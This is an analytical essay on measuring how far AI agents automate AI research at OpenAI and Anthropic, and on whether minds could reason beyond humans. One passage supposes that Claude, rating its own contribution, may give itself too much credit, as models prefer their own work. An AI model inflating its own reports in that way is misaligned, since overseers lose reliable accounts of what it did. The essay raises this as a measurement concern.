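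OpenAI then sorted the agents' output into the six phases of Epoch AI's list, from deciding to communicating. Every category grew between January and August, especially technical help and monitoring training runs. Several teams that held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one has ended its sessions to work on other improvements. High-level planning remained a minimal share of the output, but this is limited evidence about planning because a decision to drop a project takes one sentence, while the code to test it may take thousands of lines.

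How often people step in is more informative. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at tasks researchers gave them and to estimate how long each task would have taken a person. The results exclude cases where the outcome was unclear. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Agents that often need help with tasks of this length are unlikely to complete a six-month project alone.

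### Anthropic's figures

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic calculates this share by tracing merged lines back to Claude. The figure is probably a little low, because the tracing misses some of Claude's lines and the lines not attributed to Claude include code that other software generated automatically. The typical engineer merged eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

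Some of this code would not have been written without AI. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. The fixes were useful, but nobody had thought them worth four years of an engineer's time, so it would be odd to count them as four years of progress.

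Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) introduced an index that comes closer to measuring automation itself. It uses Epoch AI's scale, on which level 5 is full autonomy. Anthropic says Claude "leads" a task at level 4, where Claude does most of the work from a high-level request and a person supervises. The next levels down are collaboration and then assistance.

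The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains how Anthropic made the ratings. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work logs, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels.

In August, Claude led 26% of the work at Anthropic and at least collaborated on more than 90%, but did none of it fully autonomously. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that Claude led 1% in March, and that about 30,000 agents were working on the company's main research platform at any one time in August.

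A rise from 1% to 26% in five months is very fast, but the index exaggerates sudden changes because it counts tasks above a threshold. If many tasks were just below level 4 in March, a modest improvement could have pushed them all over it together. Claude is also rating its own contribution. Epoch AI found that models prefer their own work to better work by people, and a model with that preference might also give itself too much credit for joint work. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to its systems and have them monitor such figures, which would help.

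Even if the ratings are accurate, a task that Claude leads still takes some of a person's time. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive agents across the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked. OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 covers only its research organisation, so comparing the two ratios doesn't show that Anthropic is further ahead. Even for non-technical employees, reading everything their agents wrote would take half the working week. Staff have started building tools to keep track of their agents, and Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention now limits how much the agents can get done.

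### Why more activity doesn't mean equally fast progress

Computer engineers have a formula for this situation, called Amdahl's law. Suppose that AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest as slow as before. The whole then becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If 80 days of work in a 100-day project are done ten times faster, they take 8 days. The other 20 days of work still take 20, so the project takes 28 days, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if the 80 days shrank to nothing, the project would still take 20 days, so speeding up that part of the work could make the project at most 5 times faster.

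| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speedup if that share becomes 10 times faster | Most the overall speedup could ever be |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

The right-hand column matters most for full automation. Going from 50% to 80% raises the limit from 2 to 5, while going from 95% to 99% raises it from 20 to 100. A company could therefore automate most of its research and see a fairly modest speedup, then either see a huge one when it automates the last few tasks or get stuck on them.

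Human review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic, where engineers produce code faster than people can review it. OpenAI similarly expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate. Researchers also have to wait for experiments to finish, even when an agent writes the code quickly.

Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same mixture of work, but they don't. Once code takes little time to write, a researcher might test ten ideas instead of spending a week deciding which one to test. The discussion of an analysis by Kwa, a researcher at METR, shows how much this matters for Anthropic's eightfold rise in code. Suppose engineers spent half their time on work other than coding, and every line of code still needed as much of that other work as before. Even if writing code took no time, they could produce only twice as much of it.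 To produce eight times as much, they would need to have spent seven-eighths of their time coding. It seems likelier that engineers now write a lot of code they would once have skipped, and the extra code is probably worth less per line.

### Asking the staff

A more direct approach is to ask researchers how much more they get done with AI, which is called uplift. Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have been doing anyway. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

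Surveys like this have a poor record. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff, which the company had used in its February risk report, and found that it provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and METR objected to the survey's framing. In its own survey, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and the value of what people produced, because someone who finishes four times as many small tasks may not have produced four times as much value. METR still warns that people struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions accurately.

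Between February and June 2025, METR ran a trial in which experienced open-source developers worked on real tasks in their own projects. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers took about 20% longer when they were allowed to use it, but afterwards they believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

So a task that would have taken 100 minutes took 120, and the developers thought it had taken 80, which is an error of a factor of 1.5. If Anthropic's researchers were wrong by the same factor, their 4x would really be about 2.7x, which is still a lot. But they are different people with much better tools, so their error could easily be larger or smaller.

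METR began a follow-up study in August 2025, but the popularity of AI made its results unreliable. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do any of their work without AI (METR, 2026). Those who benefited most from AI were presumably the most likely to refuse, so the study probably underestimated the speedup. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who signed up, and it couldn't reliably measure the time of people who ran several agents at once. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its data only very weak evidence of how much more. The 2025 slowdown is therefore a poor guide to what current agents do, though it is still a good reason to distrust people's impressions.

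Even an accurate uplift figure would not measure how much faster AI is improving, since progress also depends on compute. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* compares estimates of the uplift needed to double the overall pace of progress. Anthropic thought it would take about 40x, roughly ten times the uplift it had observed. Redwood's author guesses that making researchers 5 times faster would be enough, and reads the model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as requiring about 8 times.

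These differences are large. If progress grows as some fixed power of researchers' speed, AI that really made researchers four times as fast would make progress 1.3 times as fast on Anthropic's view, 1.6 times on the AI Futures Project's and 1.8 times on Redwood's. So people who agree on how much AI speeds up researchers could still disagree about whether progress has sped up modestly or nearly doubled.

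### METR's measurement of progress at Anthropic

One way to avoid these difficulties is to measure how fast the models are improving and then estimate how much of any acceleration AI caused. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) does this and is the best evidence so far about progress rather than activity. Its main limitation is that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

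METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

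The public part of the case uses an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. The Chinese outlet 新智元 reports in *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026) that Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year and have gained about 29 a year since October 2025, 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). But a point near the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point near the bottom only if METR has estimated the difficulty of the questions correctly. Under other reasonable choices, the ratio ranges from 1.1 to 2.9.

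The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from every developer. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that including Anthropic's unreleased models also matters. With only the public models, someone could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace.

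METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, though the evidence for this is redacted. METR believes that other causes played a larger part when the acceleration began in late 2025. The 80% figure is a judgement by people who saw a lot of private data, and outsiders can't check it.

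Anthropic's view is close to METR's. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic reportedly thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the speedup might plausibly have passed 2 already. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

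I think Anthropic has probably accelerated by a factor of between 1.3 and 2, and that AI caused a good part of this. But the benchmarks mostly consist of tasks with clear goals and checkable results, which agents are best at. Agents could be improving twice as fast on these tasks while their research judgement improves more slowly.

### When will AI research be fully automated?

METR's assessment has already changed some forecasts. In 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research in 2027, and it has been revising its dates ever since. In April 2026, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

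Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added a method based on uplift in their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so they track uplift minus 1 and assume it doubles at regular intervals. An uplift of 1.5 would grow to 2, 3, 5 and 9 over four doublings. They extend the curve until it reaches the level they expect of an Automated Coder.

The November forecast is about a harder milestone, the "Superhuman AI Researcher". A company reaches this milestone when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect this in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast in the group, and he gave only a 50% chance that the milestone would arrive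 before 2029.

They calculate that if METR is right, AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In their August model, the chance of this happening by November was less than 4%, even with Kokotajlo's aggressive settings. They then tried several ways of projecting from the new figure and from other recent data.

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
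| Extend the growth in uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the growth in Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much uplift each index point adds | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only the simulations that match the 1.7x | February 2027 (median) |

The agreement between these methods counts for less because they share so much evidence. Most of that evidence comes from one company, and much of it is either the company's own reports or a single estimate by METR. If METR's estimate is too high, several of the dates are too early.

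If Anthropic's progress is 1.3 times its old rate, the low end of METR's range, and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI's contribution is only about 1.24x. Ryan Greenblatt, a forecaster whom Mowshowitz quotes, had expected 1.15x to 1.3x this year, so this result would give him no reason to change his forecast dates. When a well-considered model gives an observation less than a 4% chance, either the model or the observation may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues consider how their model could have failed but reach no firm conclusion.

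Other forecasters expect full automation later. In February 2026, METR published a simpler, deliberately conservative model by Thomas Kwa that applied Amdahl's law to research labour. Its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research was late 2032. It came out before Mythos Preview and before METR's work at Anthropic, so Kwa might choose different inputs today. FutureSearch, which worked on the original *AI 2027* forecast, predicted that superhuman coders would take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters thought. To explain its scepticism, it quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who named "Actually making it work" as the main bottleneck for coding agents.

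Surveys of AI researchers have given much later dates. In late 2023, AI Impacts asked 2,778 of them when machines would outperform people at every task, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. I give this survey little weight now, because outperforming people at every task is harder than automating AI research, and most of the respondents had never used an agent that could work for an hour.

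People who expect automated AI research in 2027 and people who expect it in the 2030s disagree mainly about the work that still needs a person. The early forecasters think this work will shrink as the rest has. The later ones can accept every figure in Anthropic's index and still argue that Claude may come to lead nearly everything while people keep making a few decisions that nobody can safely hand over. For instance, in 127 cases where Anthropic's researchers had already chosen a strong next step, a judge preferred Claude's suggestion only about 20% of the time.

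For this reason, a further rise in the share of work that Claude leads would be weak evidence that AI systems can automate AI research. Benjamin Todd, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, extended Anthropic's graph and found that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that the research would plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. A rise in the share of work at level 5, which is still zero, would be stronger evidence, especially if that work included choosing problems and deciding which results to believe.

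A company could also test the disagreement directly by randomly assigning real research questions either to agents with no human help or to its usual teams of people and agents. Experts would then judge the results without knowing which group produced them. If the early forecasters are right, the agents working alone should come close to matching the mixed teams during 2027. If the mixed teams still do much better at the end of that year, the later forecasts will look much more plausible.

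## Is human reasoning near the limit of what any mind could do?

If human reasoning is about as good as reasoning can be, automated AI researchers might be faster or more numerous than people, but they would never have a thought that no person could have. Psychologists and neuroscientists have measured many of the limits on human thought, and the causes of those limits suggest whether a mind built differently would share them.

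### Measured limits and their causes

People can keep very little in mind at once. The psychologist Nelson Cowan concluded in 2001 that working memory, which holds the information someone is currently using, has room for only about four items. An older and more famous estimate was seven. Experts get around the limit largely by grouping information into larger items, as a chess master may do by remembering a familiar arrangement of pieces as a single unit. But a researcher who wants to know how ten unfamiliar quantities affect one another has to consider a few at a time.

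People also turn information into action slowly. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister surveyed tasks as different as typing, perception and memory, and found rates of around 10 bits per second, according to *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026). One bit is the information needed to answer a question with two equally likely answers. A very fast typist produces about ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits per second. The measure counts only differences that change the outcome, so hitting a key harder adds nothing because the text stays the same.

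A low rate of output doesn't mean poor reasoning. When an interviewer put a similar figure, 50 bits per second, to the physicist David Deutsch in TNO's *David Deutsch on the development and application of AI* (2022), he answered that brain processes run partly in parallel and that people don't work by checking every option. A chess player, for example, tries to understand the position. That is a fair defence of human thinking, but a mind that understood the position equally well and could also check a billion continuations would play better.

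Some of these limits come from the brain's energy supply. *Less is More* (2025) argues that this supply drastically restricts working memory and the rate at which neurons operate. A brain runs on about 20 watts and must fit inside a skull that can pass through a birth canal. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* asks whether thermodynamics limits any intelligence made of neurons, and the scientists it interviewed thought the question worth pursuing. Any such limit would be specific to neurons. A large data centre can draw hundreds of megawatts, more than ten million times as much power as a brain, and doesn't share the brain's size limit.

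### Human intelligence as an adaptation to limits

*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) argues that three limits may explain much of what seems distinctive about human intelligence: people have short lives, each person has one brain of fixed capacity, and nobody can copy the contents of one brain into another.

Short lives force people to learn from few examples. Anyone who needed to see thousands of tigers before recognising one would not have survived. Even a long life lasts less than a million hours, so at 150 words a minute a person could hear at most nine billion words. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, on more than 400 billion word fragments, which Griffiths compares to five thousand years of continuous speech. People can learn from much less because they are born with strong, evolved inductive biases.

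A brain of fixed capacity has to break problems into parts. Researchers have used computers to prove that any scrambled Rubik's cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, but the shortest solutions have little pattern and fill a gigantic lookup table. The fastest human solvers take around 50 moves, using intermediate goals, such as completing one side, and a few dozen to a few hundred memorised sequences. This method takes more moves but suits a human brain much better, because it fits in a short booklet.

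Griffiths describes this trade-off with a formula. A sensible thinker chooses the line of thought *c* that maximises

(expected value of the decision reached after *c*) − (cost of *c*)

Much of human error comes from shortcuts that suit a brain with little capacity to spare. Even if human reasoning is close to the best possible for such a brain, a mind with more capacity could do better. For example, suppose an hour spent checking one more variant of sparse attention would improve a decision by $50 on average. A researcher whose time costs $150 an hour should trust a hunch instead, while an agent that costs $22 an hour, as in the weak-to-strong experiment, should do the check. Both choices are rational, but the agent will make fewer mistakes.

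People need language, teaching and scientific journals because they cannot copy their brains. A machine can pass on what it has learned by copying its parameters exactly, and a thousand copies can gather experience at the same time.

Griffiths concludes that machines without these limits may have a different kind of intelligence, which is a weaker claim than saying they will have a better one. Go experts have found some AI moves alien because the moves had no goal people could identify and only made winning slightly more likely many turns later. Machines also share some human limits. When data are scarce, as in particle physics, a machine has to learn from few examples too. An automated AI researcher limited to four large training runs a year would be in the same position, so it would need the kind of judgement that people developed under similar limits. Today's agents also share many of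 their findings as people do, by writing them down for one another.

### Are people universal explainers?

Deutsch accepts that human brains are slow and small, but denies that any other mind could understand something that people can't. In *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argues that thinkers differ in what they can understand only because of speed and memory. A machine could think faster than people or remember more, but he argues that people could use the same technology to catch up.

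The argument relies on universality, an idea from the theory of computation. In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a fixed table of rules. Some of these machines are universal, meaning that with enough time and tape they can run any program that any computer can run. *The end of radical concept nativism* (2025) gives two reasons to think that human minds are universal too. Turing based his machine on a mathematician working with pencil and paper, and many people learn programming languages that are universal. Some universal machines have fewer than two dozen rules, so a patient person could carry them out by hand. If Turing's machines can carry out any step-by-step procedure, as most computer scientists believe, then a person with enough time and paper could compute anything that any mind that works by computation could.

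Deutsch extends this from computing to understanding. The online discussion *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai* quotes his reply in *The Beginning of Infinity* to the astronomer Martin Rees, who had suggested that some aspects of reality might be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if people lack only speed or memory, computers can make up the difference. To claim that people lack something no computer could supply is to claim that part of the world has no explanation at all, which he regards as no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

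But universality doesn't determine how long a computation takes. On Carlsmith's central estimate, a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations per second. Someone doing one operation per second by hand, without stopping, would need about 32 million years to reproduce one second of another person's thinking. Very simple systems can also be universal. A table of two dozen rules is enough, and nobody expects such a table to discover a better way to train neural networks.

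A long proof shows what difference this could make to research. Suppose the shortest proof of a theorem about neural networks is twenty billion words long. A person who read it at the speed of speech from birth, without ever sleeping, would be less than halfway through at the age of a hundred. A thousand mathematicians could divide the proof and read twenty million words each in a little over a year of full-time work. Each step of a formal proof depends on only a few earlier ones, so they could check every step, though a proof checker could do this more reliably. They would all then know that the theorem was true.

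But none of them would have followed the whole argument. If its important feature were how its thousands of parts fit together, and no summary captured that, nobody would see it. A machine that could keep all the parts in view might notice that the same structure proved three other theorems, which would make it a better theorist than any person.

Theorems with proofs of this length exist. Suppose a formula gave, from the length of any provable statement, an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof. A program could then decide whether any statement was provable by trying every proof up to that limit, but logicians have shown that no program can do this for ordinary mathematics. So no such formula exists, and the shortest proofs of some short statements are too long for any person or machine. Nobody knows how many useful theorems have proofs that are too long for people but short enough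 for machines.

Deutsch concedes that some versions of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, would take anyone longer than the age of the universe to solve. But he argues that people can add whatever hardware a machine has. Patel doubts that anyone can expand a brain's speed and memory so easily. One participant in the online discussion adds that when a person relies on a tool, the understanding may belong to the person and the tool together. The participant says that as a small child they could have learned to manipulate the symbols of logic without knowing why anyone would want to.

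Deutsch guesses that an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone made intricate enough changes to its neurons, which means that the important difference between apes and people is in the software. But if software matters that much, the universality of the hardware can't show that human software is the best possible. Deutsch would say that people have crossed the only threshold that counts, the ability to create explanations. But two minds with that ability could still differ enormously in how often they find a good explanation.

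Deutsch seems committed to differences that large even among people. Patel pointed out that more than a fifth of American adults score at the lowest level on a literacy survey, where people can't reliably do tasks such as totaling a bank deposit slip. Deutsch attributed this to culture and choice, and said that these adults could in principle learn quantum computing. If so, two people can have the same potential while one does research and the other struggles with a form, and we can infer very little from their equal potential about what either will achieve.

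His position therefore allows for a machine that makes a century's worth of discoveries in a year. He claims only that people could eventually understand them, perhaps with a great deal of help.

### Truths that human concepts can't reach

Other philosophers think some truths will always be beyond people. Colin McGinn calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property. A dog is closed to the properties of electrons, and he thinks people are closed in the same way to the explanation of how brains produce consciousness. The linguist Noam Chomsky similarly distinguishes problems, which people have not solved yet, from mysteries, which they never could.

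Biology gives some support to the view that there are things people can't understand. Being able to understand everything would not have helped people survive, so natural selection did not favor brains that could. McGinn conjectures more specifically that people make sense of things by breaking them into simple elements that combine according to laws. Arithmetic and chemistry can be understood this way, but he thinks consciousness can't.

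Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, reply that McGinn confuses being unable to produce the true theory of something with producing it and finding that it makes no intuitive sense. McGinn's evidence, such as the feeling that one's head is spinning, is about intuition, but he concludes that the true theory is out of reach.

People can work out facts about things they cannot visualize. For example, nobody can picture a tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube, the way they picture a cube, but they can count its corners and edges. Each corner of a cube can be described by three coordinates that are either 0 or 1, so a cube has 2³ = 8 corners. A tesseract needs four coordinates, so it has 2⁴ = 16 corners. Four edges meet at each corner and each edge joins two corners, so it has 16 × 4 / 2 = 32 edges. Similarly, physicists use quantum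 mechanics to make extremely accurate predictions but still find it bewildering.

Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, add that arguments for closure usually concern a single, unaided brain. People can't see ultraviolet light, but they have built instruments that detect it. Writing, mathematics and other people similarly extend thought. Probably no single physicist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, but the scientific community does. Since people can keep combining such aids in new ways, Boudry and colleagues expect science to slow down gradually, if it meets a limit at all, rather than stop abruptly. They challenge their opponents to show that no combination of aids would bring people any closer to solving a supposed mystery.

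This is a good answer to the claim that people will never have the true theory, but a weaker one to the claim that they will never understand it. Towell objects in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* that a notebook can store 500 variables, but its owner still has to relate them to one another a few at a time. His example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which depend on how thousands of components interact. Towell goes too far in suggesting that people can't see any pattern across hundreds of variables. Statisticians routinely find such patterns, but they do it by having a computer reduce the variables to a few, and some patterns are lost in the reduction. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020) similarly argues that a theory a machine learns from data, however accurate, is not useful to people as an explanation if applying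 it takes more working memory than they have.

*The Universe of Minds* (2014) makes a more abstract case for closure. It argues that a human brain has a finite number of possible states, so it can't have a different state for every state of a much larger mind, and therefore can't fully understand that mind. The conclusion holds if full understanding means tracking every detail. By that standard, nobody fully understands the air in a room, yet physicists can predict its pressure very well without tracking individual molecules.

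None of these positions gives a reason to expect machines to stop at the human level. If McGinn is right, the obstacle is the particular structure of human minds, and a machine with a different structure might form concepts that people can't. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued more generally that any finite mind has a structure that rules out some thoughts. Machines would then have blind spots too, but not necessarily the same ones as people. If Boudry and colleagues are right that tools have no obvious limit, that includes AI systems, and people might one day have a theory of neural networks that only a machine could have found and only a machine could use without losing track.

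### Chollet's argument that civilisation does the discovering

Most of these arguments treat reasoning as something a mind has by itself. François Chollet, who created the widely used machine learning software Keras, rejected that view in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes much of the essay and answers it point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI, which studies the risks of advanced AI.

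Chollet argues that intelligence is always specialised for a body, an environment and a culture. A human brain placed in an octopus's body, for example, might not survive for long, and he says a clever person who grew up alone in the jungle would invent nothing. People with exceptionally high IQs rarely achieve exceptional things, which suggests to Chollet that brains are not what limits progress. Billions of people have built up science over thousands of years, and he thinks that a single superhuman AI, like a single person, could not design a better AI by itself.

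He supports the claim about specialisation with the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no method of solving problems beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replies, much as Guerzhoy does about learning, that the real world presents only a small and orderly share of those problems. His illustration is a program that predicts coin tosses with a rule due to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the program gives the next toss a probability of heads of

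(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule gives 151/227, or about 67%. The rule works for coins with any bias, so it is more general than a rule that always gives 73%. But if heads and tails alternate for 16 tosses, starting with heads, Laplace's rule still gives 9/18, or 50%, while a person sees the pattern and expects heads next. People are more general predictors than Laplace's rule, and one can define predictors that are more general still. Solomonoff induction predicts using every program that could have produced the tosses so far, giving each program half the weight of one that is one bit shorter. It would eventually learn any pattern that a program can generate.

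No computer can run Solomonoff induction, because there are infinitely many programs to consider and no general way to tell which will finish. So it proves that a better predictor than humans can be defined mathematically, but not that anyone could build a much better one.

Yudkowsky also argues that differences in intelligence between people reveal little about what a mind built another way could do, just as the cleverest chimpanzee would have been a poor guide to what humans could do. An ability that required ten new genes, each carried by half the population, would appear in only about one person in a thousand, too rarely for evolution to favour the genes because of that ability. Complicated mental machinery must therefore be common to nearly everyone, and geniuses have slightly better versions of the same brain.

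His other examples come from games. Go players accumulated their knowledge over many generations, and in 2017 AlphaGo Zero surpassed it after three days of playing against itself. In 1999 the world chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against thousands of people who discussed their moves in an online forum. Both examples show that one player can outdo a large community, but neither closely resembles research. AlphaGo Zero could easily play millions of games and learn from the exact result of each. A chess team can make only one move at a time, while researchers can work on thousands of questions at once.

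The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, takes a position between the two. He agrees with Chollet that intelligence alone has rarely made individuals influential. But he argues that if communities of ordinary people make discoveries, simulating a larger community at higher speed would produce discoveries faster. He also disagrees with Chollet's claim that science advances at a steady pace, because scientists keep using its results to build better research tools.

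Barak's point seems right, and it changes what Chollet's argument can show. A machine alone would probably discover very little, but machines can have libraries and colleagues, so they can have a civilisation too. In the AI Podcast's *François Chollet*, Chollet accepts that any problem-solving process can be accelerated. He expects that improving one part of a system will make another part the bottleneck, which would limit how fast research goes but not how well a machine can reason. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he writes that he does not doubt that intelligence very different from ours could exist.

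More recently, in a post that Towell quotes, Chollet described intelligence as a "conversion ratio", which Towell takes to mean how efficiently a mind turns experience into general knowledge. Such a ratio has a maximum, so making a mind more intelligent is like making a ball rounder. Once the ball is nearly round, further work hardly improves it. According to Towell, Chollet thinks people are already close to the maximum.

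There is little evidence for that last step. People score about 85% on ARC, a set of puzzles that Chollet designed to test how well someone learns from a few examples. But people wrote the puzzles for other people to solve, so the score can't show how much better than people a learner could be. Solomonoff induction is the natural candidate for a perfect learner, but nobody can run it, so nobody has measured how close people come. Chollet also treats speed and memory as separate from intelligence. He expects external tools to give people most of the advantages of more speed and memory, but Towell's notebook example gives reason to doubt this.

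### Is human level a special point on the scale?

If human ability were close to a natural limit, machines' progress should slow as they approached the level of the best people, and then stop. The research group AI Impacts (2020) published studies of how long machines had taken to cross the range of human performance in several tasks.

| Task | Part of the human range | Time machines took to cross it |
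|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to better than any person | About 50 years |
| Go | Beginner to better than any person | Over 30 years |
| English draughts | Beginner to better than any person | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft (a video game) | Beginner to high professional | About 21 years |
| ImageNet (labelling photographs) | Untrained person to trained person | 3 years |

Machines kept improving at Go and at labelling photographs after they had passed the best humans. In Go, they improved for at least three more years, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020). Draughts does have a limit, but the rules of the game determine it. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) notes that computers have solved draughts completely, so no player of any kind could improve on their play.

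The studies also count against the expectation that machines will pass through the human range almost at once. In chess, they took half a century to get from the level of a novice to that of a champion, although Yudkowsky's description of human beings as one tiny dot in the space of possible minds might suggest a very short crossing. Machines have crossed the range faster in some newer tasks. They took three years with photographs, and Claude took less than a year to overtake skilled researchers at speeding up training code. These times depend on how much money and computing power developers spent, as well as on the difficulty of the task, so they are a poor basis for predicting how long the next crossing will take.

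All the tasks in the table have clear scores, and machines were already very good at them when AI Impacts chose them. A task on which machines had stalled just below the best people would not have made a good case study. For research as a whole, it isn't clear what crossing the human range would mean. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that minds can't be ranked on a single scale, because any overall score depends on how much weight each ability gets, and there is no single correct way to weight them.

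Whether a machine outperforms a researcher overall can depend on how much each ability counts. Suppose a machine scores 10 for finding proofs and 2 for choosing problems, and a researcher scores 5 for each. If the two abilities count equally, the machine averages 6 and the researcher 5. If choosing problems counts three times as much, the machine's average falls to 4 and the researcher's stays at 5. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI systems to remain uneven in this way, with superhuman abilities alongside mistakes that few people would make.

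## Can a system trained on human work reason better than the people it learned from?

Even if minds much better than ours are possible, companies may be building AI in a way that can't produce them. Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, and a system that only imitates people seems unlikely to reason better than they do.

### The case for a limit

Pretraining rewards a model for matching its data, including the mistakes. Suppose that 70% of the people who answer some question online make the same error and 30% get it right. A model that matches these frequencies, giving the wrong answer a probability of 0.7 and the right one 0.3, has an average penalty of 0.88 bits, the lowest possible. A more accurate model, which gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 and the wrong one 0.1, has an average penalty of 2.37 bits. Training therefore pushes the second model toward the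 first.

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) states this as a small theorem. Suppose several experts answer the same questions, each answer in the data comes from an expert picked at random, and a model imitates the data perfectly. The model then behaves like a randomly picked expert, so its average score is the average of the experts' scores. If three experts score 50, 60 and 70, the model scores 60 on average. More data and a larger network would only make the imitation more exact. On this argument, a model that learns from human researchers should be about as good as a typical one, and worse than the best.

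A more general argument comes from information theory. Let W be some fact about the world, X the human text that bears on it, and Y anything a computer produces from X. The data processing inequality states that

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

where I(X; W) is the number of bits that X reveals about W. If a photograph is too blurred to show whether a point of light is one star or two, no software can find out from that photograph alone.

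A related result concerns complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity K of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. The first billion digits of π look complicated, but a short program can print them, so their K is small. For any program *f* and input *x*,

K(*f*(*x*)) ≤ K(*x*) + K(*f*) + a constant

If *x* is all the text that people have written and *f* is a training procedure, the trained model can't be much more complex than *x* and *f* together. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) sets out both results and notes that they seem to rule out gaining anything from data that a model generates itself.

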